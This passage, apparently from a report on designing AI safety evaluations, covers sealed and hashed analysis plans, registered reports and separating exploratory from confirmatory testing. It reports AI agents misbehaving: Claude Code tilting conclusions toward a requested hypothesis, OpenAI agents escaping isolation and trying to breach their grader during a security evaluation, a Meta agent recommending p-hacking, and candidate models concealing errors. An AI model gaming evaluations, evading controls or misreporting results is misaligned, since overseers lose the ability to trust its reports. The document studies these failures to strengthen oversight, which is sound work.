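|---|---|---|---|---|
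| Estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded in its favour | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The small rise in Claude Code's supportive estimates was within statistical uncertainty, so its analyses had barely changed, but it interpreted them differently. Under neutral instructions, six of its plans required a minimum number of significant results, such as four out of six, compared with only two when it was told to favour the hypothesis. In one run, it instead adopted a rule after seeing its results, and counted 16 of 18 effects pointing in the expected direction as support. In another, it acknowledged that its conclusion depended on which summary it used, then set aside the non-significant test that its main analysis called for and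 chose a looser one.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to Claude Code leaving out decision rules, but their counts suggest that this explains little of it. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a written rule supported the hypothesis. Under the slanted instructions, 18 of the 20 runs supported it. Eight of those 20 runs had a written rule, so at least six runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. The rules that the agent wrote for itself gave little protection. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from ten under neutral instructions.

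Codex hardly changed its verdicts, although none of its neutral plans contained a rule. A missing rule therefore allows bias but doesn't necessarily cause it, and agents differ in how they respond to the same instruction. An evaluator would have to test its own agent with slanted instructions to learn how easily the agent's verdicts change.

Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent another 20 times, telling it only that it held an anti-immigration belief. Average estimates stayed the same, and the small rise in supportive verdicts could easily have been due to chance. In the experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou, assigned beliefs did shift the findings. The two results may not conflict, because Miao and colleagues compared only the result that each agent chose to report, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the results from each run, which would hide a biased choice among them.

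The study covers one question in social science, and the large effect appeared in one agent. The slanted prompt also explicitly requested selection, so Claude Code was following instructions rather than deceiving anyone. Few developers would put such a request in writing, and a subtler hint might have a smaller effect.

Even so, the results suggest that someone other than the agent that will see the numbers should write the decision rule, and that ordinary code should apply it. In the 500-task evaluation, the agent would submit a table of scores, and a script would return a verdict that the agent could comment on but not replace. Someone other than the agent should also write the rubric, because it determines the count.

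### How clinical trials divide the work

A drug company often pays for the trial of its own drug and helps write the protocol, the document that sets out who can take part, what treatment they get and which outcome decides success. An ethics committee reviews the protocol before any patient enrols. Statisticians complete a more detailed analysis plan before they learn which patients received the drug.

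While the trial runs, an independent statistician holds the key to the treatment groups and prepares interim results for a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. The committee meets in private and can recommend stopping the trial if patients are being harmed or the benefit is already clear. The company learns the recommendation but normally not the results behind it.

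Drug trials don't depend on a disinterested author. A company can write a plan that suits its drug, but outsiders review the plan, and the company can't adjust it in response to results it hasn't seen. An AI evaluation could copy this by having a separate program hold the scores and giving one person, who plays no part in the analysis, the authority to stop a dangerous test.

### Three divisions of labour for an evaluation

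In the simplest arrangement, people write the plan and an AI carries it out. The AI then can't choose a convenient definition or limit. But the people may work for the developer and want the candidate to pass, and the AI still has to interpret whatever they left vague.

The executor's judgement may also be poor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". People should therefore check a random sample of the executor's decisions, including transcripts it didn't flag. If it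 misread one transcript in ten, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one error.

A developer that wants to move faster can have one model write the plan and another execute it. This prevents the executor from tailoring the criterion to the results, provided the planner never sees them. The separation doesn't help if both models receive the same slanted instructions.

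Related models may also share blind spots. If a planner and a reviewer each overlook one loophole in five, independently of each other, only one in 25 will get past both. If the reviewer is a copy of the planner and overlooks the same loopholes, one in five will still get past both.

Using AI models from different companies may reduce this problem less than a developer would hope. Alizadeh and colleagues compared statistical models built by Claude Code and Codex with those of 20 human teams on 174 choices, such as which countries to include. A typical pair of Claude Code and Codex models shared 55 percent of the choices that appeared in either one. The overlap was 45 percent between Codex and a human team, and 38 percent between Claude Code and a human team. Both agents also rarely included Eastern Europe, while a quarter of the human teams included it.

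An AI author can also leave loopholes such as "server fault" without meaning to. Evaluators can look for them by giving a third model the draft plan and 500 made-up transcripts, seven of which contain concealments, and asking it to reach a pass without breaking the plan. The author can then close any loopholes it finds before the real evaluation starts. All three models may miss the same loophole, so a person should try as well.

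The strongest separation comes from an outside body, which can either write the plan or only hold it. If it holds a plan the developer wrote, the developer can't quietly change the limit from four to five, but the plan may be lenient from the start. If the outside body writes the plan, it can set a stricter limit, though it may know too little about the candidate to write good tasks.

In both cases it needs the developer's cooperation. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings, but said that a concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report.

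### From a hashed plan to an independent comparison

These divisions achieve little if the executor can edit the plan. Suppose an outside body holds the plan for the 500 tasks. Before the candidate sees a task, the holder runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a string of 64 characters. Changing even a comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. The holder publishes the string with a timestamp but keeps the plan secret until after the verdict. Anyone can then recompute the string from the released plan to check that the plan hasn't changed.

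The holder should add random text to the file, because someone could otherwise guess the contents of a short plan and check each guess against the hash. A public registry should also list every hash for the evaluation. Otherwise an author could register two plans, one with a limit of four and one with a limit of ten, and reveal whichever suited the result.

The holder next tests the analysis code on made-up scores. Four flags in 500 should give a pass, five should give a fail, and a table with only 499 scores should give an error instead of a verdict. The holder then freezes and hashes the code, the rubric and the judge's version.

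The executor then gets only the permissions it needs. It can start runs and read the server log, but it can't edit the frozen files or delete transcripts, and it can't see any scores until it has settled the exclusions. Its credentials allow 500 runs and perhaps 20 replacements, so it can't use them to repeat the whole evaluation. Code enforced a similar constraint on Anthropic's automated researchers by freezing their papers before returning a score.

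Permissions work only if the agent can't get around them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models evaded the controls meant to isolate them, according to Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA*. Amodei recounts in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) that they also tried to breach the system grading them. Those agents were test subjects, not evaluators, but an evaluator agent may have the same abilities, so the logs should go to a machine it can't reach.

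The evaluation software adds an entry to a deviation log whenever a setting or step differs from the plan. Each entry records the time, the planned step, what happened instead and whether anyone could see the scores at that point. The agent can add an explanation, but it doesn't decide which deviations are logged.

Finally, someone who took no part in the evaluation compares the plan with the report. They check the hashes, rerun the frozen code on the stored scores and reach their own verdict before reading the agent's. A program can confirm the model version and account for all 500 tasks, but a person has to check that the judge applied the rubric as its author intended. The comparison should cover the written conclusion as well as the figures, because in the social-science study a reviewer who looked only at Claude Code's estimates would have seen almost nothing wrong.

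### Amending the plan when something unforeseen happens

A plan this strict could ruin an evaluation if something unexpected goes wrong. Gringras, for example, had to add new sycophancy questions after data collection had begun. Clinical trials allow such changes through formal amendments. Researchers record the change and the reason for it, get approval, and give the protocol a new version number.

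Suppose the logging server fails and the evaluator loses the test logs for 60 of the 500 runs. The judge can't tell whether those runs had a failure that the system could have concealed, and the plan has no rule for missing logs. Dropping the 60 runs would weaken the test. With the remaining 440, a system with a true rate of 2 percent would score four or fewer 6.0 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent standard.

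The executor would pause and send the plan's holder a request that describes the fault and lists the affected runs, but contains no scores. The holder, who hasn't seen the scores either, could approve 60 new tasks or lower the limit to three, which would reduce the chance of a false pass to 2.3 percent. The amended plan would then be hashed and the old version kept. The change would have to apply to all 60 runs, whatever the candidate had done in them. The final report would include the amendment and, where possible, the verdict under the original plan.

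The person who can stop a dangerous test may need to see the results as they come in, so they shouldn't approve amendments to the plan. For the same reason, a monitoring committee that has seen a clinical trial's interim results should not help decide whether to change its main outcome. If the person who can stop the test does so, the result should be recorded as "incomplete", even if the count so far is low.

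An executor that can read the transcripts may still guess which runs count against the candidate and report faults only in those. Software that scans every server log for faults would reduce this risk. Deadlines create another risk, because a holder who knows that the release is due on Thursday may approve a doubtful change. To counter this, the plan can state that the candidate doesn't pass until the holder has made a decision. Once anyone involved has seen the scores, it is too late to amend the plan, and any new analysis belongs in a separate part of the report.

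### Who fixes the tests under the embedded-evaluator commitments

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The main terms of Anthropic's pledge, as Infobae reports them, are that evaluators would have access comparable to that of internal risk teams and could publish without editorial control, and that Anthropic couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. These terms protect the reporting of results, but they don't settle who chooses the tests or the pass criterion.

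According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told Reuters in October that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods and criteria, while Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI held that laboratories and assessors should agree on the scope before testing. Both companies choose their own evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, doesn't specify how independent reviews should work.

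Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to a real separation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have access to internal systems and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can challenge them publicly. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers get narrowly defined investigations and need approval to publish.

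OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four assessors are more limited. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run. Apollo Research will test four stated claims, including "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion." This wording doesn't define "strong" or specify whether one case in 10,000 runs would refute the claim. thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which the independent comparison is meant to check. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

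An embedded evaluator is well placed to compare a plan with the company's logs, but after weeks of working with a candidate it can no longer write a plan without knowing how the candidate behaves. Standards would have to deal with this conflict, perhaps by giving the two jobs to separate teams in one organisation. METR already separates some of its work this way. Its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

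## Registered reports: reviewing an evaluation before it is run

An evaluator that follows its plan exactly can still mislead people if the plan is poor or the developer never publishes the result. Preregistration prevents neither problem, since researchers can register a bad plan or quietly drop a registered study if they dislike the result. A registered report addresses both, because reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and a journal promises to publish the study whatever the result.

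Researchers can preregister a study on their own, but a registered report also needs a commitment from someone else. People sometimes confuse the two. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026), for example, treats the terms as synonyms. The journal *Cortex* launched registered reports in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer them, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists.

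### The two stages of review

At stage 1, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can ask for changes before the evaluation is run. For example, they might have caught the faulty "sycophancy" questions that Gringras registered.

If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", which means it will publish the study as long as the researchers follow the approved plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. After that, the researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval.

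At stage 2, the researchers submit the finished paper. Reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. They can't reject the paper over dull results or new doubts about the method. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* adds that deviations from the plan are easier to spot than with ordinary preregistration, because reviewers assess both the plan and the final paper.

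In the 500-task evaluation, stage 1 reviewers would read the rubric, a sample of the tasks, the exclusion rules and the limit of four concealments. The developer couldn't then argue that the limit was too strict if the count turned out to be six, and a reviewer who distrusted the developer couldn't demand a limit of two if the count was three.

### What happened when journals promised to publish

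Journals have long preferred studies that confirm their hypotheses, so researchers have a reason to leave other results unpublished. This is known as the file-drawer problem. If registered reports reduce it, they should contain more negative results.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard articles. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the standard articles.

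Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap. But researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports, since a journal will publish the study even if the hypothesis fails. The format may also attract researchers who were already careful.

A calculation suggests that riskier hypotheses can't explain the whole gap. Suppose a study detects a real effect 90 percent of the time and, when there is no effect, mistakenly finds one 5 percent of the time. If 46 percent of the hypotheses in registered reports were true, about 44 percent of the results would be positive, as Scheel and colleagues found. But even if every hypothesis in the standard articles were true, only 90 percent of their results would be positive, not the observed 96 percent. To reach 96 percent honestly, researchers would have to test almost only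 true hypotheses and almost never miss a real effect.

*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) compared each of 170 registered reports with two standard articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible, and found a smaller gap. On average, the results at least partly supported 46 percent of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78 percent of those in a standard article. O'Mahony counted every hypothesis and included partial support, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Matching also can't show whether the hypotheses were equally risky, and O'Mahony says further research is needed to establish cause and effect.

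However, advance review did not make hypotheses easier to identify. About 69 percent of hypotheses in registered reports were clearly identifiable, compared with 68 percent in standard articles. O'Mahony also cites later work by Scheel that found many hypotheses in registered reports too vague for readers to tell how the researchers had tested them. Reviewers of a safety evaluation should therefore reject any plan whose pass criterion lacks a number and a statistical test.

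### What developers leave out of system cards

In safety testing, the developer usually decides what to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It notes that some reports include only results from models with safeguards in place, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. In more general capability tests, companies have tried several versions of a model to get a good score, or compared a new model with competitors' outdated scores. The paper warns that similar practices could spread to safety testing.

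Suppose the candidate conceals errors in three of the 500 tasks when a second model checks its reports, and in 12 when it works alone. The developer could truthfully publish the first count and omit the second, even if many customers will use the candidate without the checker. Or it could test eight behaviours, find that the candidate fails on two, and report only the other six. Readers can't notice a missing result unless they know the developer planned the test.

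Some results go unpublished because the developer drops the candidate model. A model that fails and is never released may have no system card, yet its failure could be important evidence about a successor trained in much the same way. The promise to publish should therefore take effect when testing begins, whether or not the model is released.

### The promises and who makes them

A journal only has to promise publication. A safety evaluation also needs a promise about what the developer will do if the candidate fails.

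| Promise | Who makes it | Possible terms for the 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The approved method will stand | Developer and reviewers | Neither reopens the rubric or the limit after seeing the count |
| Every planned result will appear | Developer | It publishes the count, exclusions and verdict on release or within 30 days of the last run, whichever is earlier |
| The developer can't suppress the verdict | Reviewers | A contract lets them publish it if the developer misses the deadline |
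| A failure has a consequence | Developer | With 16 or more concealments, it retrains the candidate and tests it on new tasks before any release |

The last promise is the hardest to enforce, because a developer can lose a great deal by delaying a release, while a journal loses little by publishing a negative result. Reviewers usually cannot stop a release, but they can report the broken promise alongside the failed result. The plan can also require the developer to explain its decision before the model goes on sale.

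These promises also change the developer's incentives. Guaranteed publication may encourage scientists to test riskier hypotheses, but a developer that has to publish its failures has a reason to propose easy tests. Reviewers can check for this by asking how an older model performed on similar tasks. If a model that often conceals errors in real use concealed none in the pilot, the tasks are probably too easy. Reviewers could also require tests of certain behaviours, so the developer can't leave one out to avoid an embarrassing result.

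### Who could review the plan

Reviewers need to understand AI evaluation, have no stake in the release and be able to keep test questions secret. Government institutes are one possibility. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests that impartial bodies should keep and run unpublished test sets. It names the members of the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an international group of government bodies, as suited to this work. These bodies could also review plans, provided that none reviews an evaluation it designed. ISED also advises evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer, and reviewers should do the same.

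Someone other than the publisher can do the review. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a group of volunteer scientists, reviews plans and finished papers independently of any journal, and researchers can then publish in a participating journal. A similar panel could review safety evaluations, even though no journal decides what goes into a system card.

### Experiments with advance review in machine learning

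Machine-learning researchers have already tried this format. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes the second of two workshops held in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers submitted a proposal without experimental results, reviewers assessed its arguments and experimental design, and the researchers ran the experiments after acceptance. The organisers hoped to make researchers less preoccupied with beating the best previous score, and to stop groups from unknowingly repeating one another's unpublished failures.

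Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues published 23 papers from the first workshop in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, on topics such as object detection, video generation and Atari games. The workshops showed that researchers would submit plans for advance review, but the format did not become routine at NeurIPS. The computer science bibliography dblp lists only the two events on its page *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*.

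Preregistration of any kind was still "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation" in March 2026, according to Gringras. Newer reporting standards include questions about it. In their checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask whether a report states what evidence would overturn its conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether a public plan existed before anyone built the evaluation, and whether it specified the intended claims and the rules for choosing tasks. A developer could answer yes to all these questions even if nobody had reviewed its plan.

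Vaccaro goes further and urges conferences and journals to offer registered reports, as some already do, perhaps with a separate track for preregistered studies. This would help academic research on AI agents but do less for pre-release tests, because companies often publish those themselves.

Outside reviewers might also catch practical failures. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) discloses that a script written to enforce its preregistration rules was never properly connected to the project, with no evidence that it ever ran. A stage 1 reviewer could have asked for a demonstration that the script worked.

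### When testing has to finish in days

Stage 1 review typically delays a study by several months, while a developer may have only days to test a finished model. Few developers would hold back a model that long while reviewers discussed a rubric. McCaslin and colleagues note that commercial schedules already put evaluators under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely.

The best way to limit delays from review is to review a reusable protocol before the candidate model exists. Reviewers would approve the rubric, exclusions, limit and consequences once, along with a procedure for writing new tasks. For each candidate, the developer would add the model's identifier, and an outside body would supply 500 fresh tasks. Only a change to the protocol would need another review. If a review took six weeks and the developer tested six models a year, one six-week review would replace 36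 weeks of reviewing.

A reusable protocol can become outdated. A rubric written for reports on code might miss concealment by a new model that also controls a web browser. Approval could expire after a year, or sooner if a candidate model gains new tools. Reusing a protocol also gives the developer more time to train models for that kind of task, even if the questions are new.

Reviewers can work faster in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the journal *Royal Society Open Science* recruited nearly 900 scientists who were willing to review stage 1 plans within 24 to 48 hours, and aimed to finish the first round in seven days. An evaluation panel could also book reviewers for a fixed date, although it would have far fewer qualified people to choose from.

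### Keeping the test secret

Publishing a plan can also spoil the test by letting the tasks leak into training data. Suppose the candidate learned from a leak to report honestly on half of the 500 tasks but still concealed errors in 2 percent of the others. Its chance of passing would rise from 2.8 percent to 44 percent. In tests of weapons knowledge, the questions themselves may be dangerous to publish.

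Sealed registration avoids most of this. The reviewers read the full plan in confidence, and its holder publishes the hash with a short public version that gives the behaviour, the number of tasks, the limit, the consequence of a failure and the deadline for results. ISED similarly recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. When evaluators can't release a dataset, it suggests they explain how they made and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

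The developer shouldn't see the 500 tasks in advance either. This departs from an ordinary registered report, in which the researchers write their own plan. The developer would have to agree to the consequences of failing after seeing only the rubric and some sample tasks, so it would have to trust the reviewers to reject unfair tasks.

A sealed plan also has to be opened eventually, or readers can't tell whether the evaluator followed it. In 2018, Hardwicke and colleagues reported that only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted registered reports required researchers to make the approved plan public. For dangerous material, McCaslin and colleagues propose giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including its statement in the developer's report.

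### If developers refuse

A developer may refuse to promise publication, or agree and then withdraw when early results look bad. A public register can make withdrawals visible by listing every approved evaluation and requiring a reason for each one that stops, but developers can still decline to take part.

The history of clinical trial registration suggests that voluntary registration may not be enough without outside pressure. A 1997 US law required registration for some trials, and by 2005 an international committee of medical editors had made it a condition of publication in their journals. Even then, some researchers registered late or never published their results. For AI, regulators or large customers could require a reviewed evaluation plan before they approve or buy a model.

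Outside researchers can test a model that is already on sale without the developer's permission. They could submit a registered report to a journal and publish the results whatever they were. This would reduce selective disclosure, but the results would come too late to inform the release decision, and the developer wouldn't have agreed to act on a failure.

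## Exploratory and confirmatory work by fast-iterating AI researchers

A registered report covers only the faults that researchers thought to include in the plan. Safety testing, like particle physics, therefore needs open searches as well as planned tests, and the two produce different kinds of evidence.

Confirmatory work tests a claim on fresh data, following a fixed plan. Exploratory work looks for claims worth testing, so the investigator can change the question, the tasks or the method at any point. The 500-task evaluation could be either kind. If the evaluator agent follows a registered plan on tasks it has never used, a count of four supports the claim that the candidate's true rate is below 2 percent, with a known risk of error. If the agent tried several wordings of the tasks and four was the lowest count, the result justifies only another test.

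One verified transcript proves that the candidate can conceal an error, even if the agent found the transcript by exploring. It doesn't show how often this happens or in what circumstances. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failure cases (individual examples) from failure modes (patterns that predict when a model will fail). An agent can find a failure case by exploring, but it needs a confirmatory test to establish a failure mode.

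Surprises also give researchers ideas for planned tests. For example, one of the tests Anthropic added after its cybersecurity incidents is a misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution within the rules.

### How an agent loses track of the difference

An agent that runs thousands of short experiments a day can easily confuse exploratory runs with confirmatory ones, unlike a person who explores for a month and then runs one careful test. Suppose the agent spends the morning trying 1,000 wordings of the instructions, each on 500 tasks, to learn what provokes concealment. If the candidate's true rate is 2 percent under every wording, about 28 of the wordings will produce a passing count by luck. The agent records one of these as "3 in 500 with standard instructions". That afternoon it reads the note, mistakes the result for a confirmatory test, and reports a pass.

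An agent that tries 1,000 wordings and reports one may not remember the other 999. In Anthropic's repair experiments, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents began each attempt in a fresh session and relied on a memory file for what they had already tried. If such a file kept only the successes, neither the agent nor its readers would know what else it had tried. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons an agent discarded.

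The evaluation software should therefore keep that record. It can require each run to be labeled exploratory or confirmatory before it starts, and block later changes to the label.

### Fresh tasks and repeated looks

The simplest way to separate exploratory from confirmatory work resembles physicists' practice of developing an analysis on a sample of data that they then discard. The agent explores on one set of tasks, and the evaluator keeps another 500 tasks sealed, with no access for the agent, until the plan is final. The evaluator opens the sealed set once. After that, those tasks are useful only for exploration, and the next confirmatory test needs new ones.

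An evaluator may want to check the count before all 500 tasks are finished, because a clearly honest candidate shouldn't need them all. But each check adds another chance of error. If a researcher tests for a nonexistent effect at the 5 percent level after each of five equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14 percent.

The table applies this to a system with a true rate of exactly 2 percent. In the second column, the agent repeats the 5 percent test at each look. It can't pass the candidate after 100 tasks, because the test needs at least 149.

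| Tasks completed | Highest passing count, no adjustment | Chance of a false pass at this look | Highest passing count, 5% budget | Budget spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0% | None | 0% |
| 200 | 0 | 1.76% | 0 | 1.76% |
| 300 | 1 | 0.95% | 1 | 0.95% |
| 400 | 3 | 2.69% | 2 | 0.51% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.68% | 4 | 1.56% |
| Total | | 6.08% | | 4.78% |

The extra looks raise the chance of a false pass from 2.8 to 6.1 percent. The 6.1 percent figure is less than 14 percent because counts are whole numbers, which makes each test stricter than its nominal 5 percent. If the agent checked after every task, the chance would be about 12 percent.

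The last two columns show an error budget, in which the evaluator decides in advance how much of a total 5 percent risk each look may use. The only change needed here is to lower the limit at 400 tasks from three to two. A system with a true rate of 1 percent would then pass about 48 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when the agent looks only at the end. In about 31 percent of evaluations, it would pass without needing the last 100 tasks. The software should reveal the count only at the planned looks. Stopping early to fail a candidate uses none of the budget, because a candidate with five concealments can't pass anyway.

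Another method lets the agent look as often as it likes. Imagine that it starts with $1 and bets, task by task, that the candidate is better than the limit. Each task without a concealment multiplies the money by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.0153, and each concealment multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. These factors compare a system that conceals errors 0.5 percent of the time with one at 2 percent. If the candidate really is at 2 percent, the agent gains nothing on average:

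0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1

The chance that the agent's money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator can pass the candidate as soon as it does. A candidate with no concealments passes after 198 tasks. With three concealments in 500 tasks the agent has about $30, and with four it has about $7. Allowing unlimited looks at the results means that four concealments in 500 tasks no longer guarantee a pass.

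### A test set that can answer several questions

Agents that improve their methods step by step benefit from repeated feedback from hidden data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a reusable holdout, a set of data kept back for checking results more than once. The analyst can study a training set freely but can query the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout.

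Suppose the agent asks how often a new rubric flags a transcript. The program computes the answer on both the training and holdout sets. If the two answers are close, it returns the training-set answer, so the agent learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, which also has noise added, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

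Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random data. They gave an imaginary analyst 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could have an expected accuracy above 50 percent on new data. The analyst used the holdout first to help choose 500 measurements and then to check the resulting predictor. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63 percent. When the analyst accessed the holdout only through Thresholdout, the false improvement disappeared.

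The method needs a lot of data to detect small differences. The threshold in that experiment was 4 percentage points, twice the limit in the 500-task evaluation. Under the formula in the proof, an evaluation would need more than 100 million tasks to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that 100 answers are accurate to within one percentage point. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the formula's values for direct use, and their experiment worked with far less data. Even so, a reusable holdout is better suited to tuning a rubric on a large archive of old transcripts than to distinguishing four concealments from five.

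### Testing many suspected faults

An exploring agent may list many suspected faults, some of which will be due to chance. One way to limit false findings is to divide a 5 percent error budget among the tests, giving the first suspicion 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent, and so on. The total never exceeds 5 percent, however many tests the agent runs. But the tenth suspicion gets only 0.005 percent, so the agent would need very strong evidence to confirm it.

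A gentler method controls the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. The agent can do this with the same kind of bet, except that it now bets on the fault being real. Statisticians call the resulting amount an e-value. For *K* suspected faults and a tolerated false share α, the agent ranks the e-values from largest to smallest and reports the top *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which

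*k* × (the *k*-th largest e-value) ≥ *K*/α

With 10 suspicions and a tolerated share of 10 percent, the right-hand side is 100. Suppose the four largest e-values are 120, 60, 35 and 8. Multiplied by their ranks, they give 120, 120, 105 and 32, so the agent reports the first three as faults. If it had actually tested 20 suspicions, the right-hand side would be 200 and it could report none of them, so an agent that leaves its discarded tests out of the count would report too many faults.

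Madras and colleagues had language models search for behaviour patterns in other models without such a rule, using methods from earlier research, and found that between 40 and 95 percent of the reported patterns were false. They then used half of each search's queries to look for possible patterns and the other half, all new queries, to test them. With the rule above, the false share fell to around the 10 percent target, but the searches found 36 percent fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries.

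Part of that loss comes from having to fix *K* in advance. An agent that allows for 20 suspicions but tests only 10 has to meet a stricter threshold than necessary. Madras and colleagues propose a method, DISCO, that can use the actual number tested. In exchange, the agent has to stop testing a suspicion at preset points, and it sees only a rough band for each e-value while choosing what to test next, which is a limited form of blinding.

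Agents don't necessarily divide their effort well between exploration and confirmation on their own. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), language models could divide a fixed number of noisy experiments between testing new candidates and re-testing old ones. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75 and 94 percent of their experiments on re-tests, which was too much compared with simple scripted strategies. The study rewarded useful discoveries, and a safety clearance justifies more re-testing than such a task does. But an evaluator that wants both exploration and confirmation should set the division in advance.

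### How working systems keep the two apart

Companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff at Meta with these experiments. The model chooses which analyses to run, but ordinary code calculates every number. Another program rejects any report that has a missing section or a table it can't trace to an approved analysis.

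These constraints worked only where code enforced them. When Daley and colleagues let the same agent draft answers for an internal question forum, which had no such checks, its answers became noticeably less accurate. Written instructions were also unreliable, because the agent sometimes failed to load the relevant ones and there was no warning when this happened.

Even when its arithmetic was correct, the agent recommended p-hacking in several sessions, for example by suggesting that staff remove days with unfavourable readings. Some staff invited this by asking whether any seven-day period was significant, or whether they could justify dropping a particular date.

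Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments that someone extended after seeing the results. The audit allows people to look anywhere while debugging. That freedom helped in one case, when the agent took ten minutes to find that a metric was double-counting on certain days, which would otherwise have taken a day. But a decision to launch should rest on the measures, success criteria and duration that staff chose beforehand. Daley and colleagues don't report how often the p-hacking occurred or how much of it the audits catch, and an audit of a finished session may come too late to stop a decision.

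In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the separation between exploratory and confirmatory work into an agent for brain-imaging research. If a planned analysis fails, the agent can propose follow-ups, but the original verdict stands. Code rejects any follow-up that changes the question or removes an adjustment, and raises the standard of evidence with each follow-up the agent tries. A successful follow-up counts as exploratory until it also succeeds on data the agent has never used.

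Wei and colleagues found that CONFIRM endorsed at most 3 percent of 150 deliberately flawed claims, while the systems they compared it with endorsed 23 to 38 percent. But the flaws were of the kinds its checks test for, so it may do worse on other flaws. It also endorsed at most 61 percent of the claims that published research supports, which shows that a strict rule can leave out many supported claims.

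### Held-out tests for automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues used three sets of tests for their automated researchers. The first was three to five benchmarks for each failure, on which the agents tried to raise their scores. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. The second was a further benchmark that their instructions never mentioned and whose files the operating system prevented them from reading. The third was a set of Petri audits with newly invented scenarios.

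The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so it could no longer serve as an independent check on the chosen method. They acknowledge this and treat the Petri audits, which played no part in the choice, as the real test. They also warn that the winning score on the agents' own benchmarks is too high because it was the best of roughly 150.

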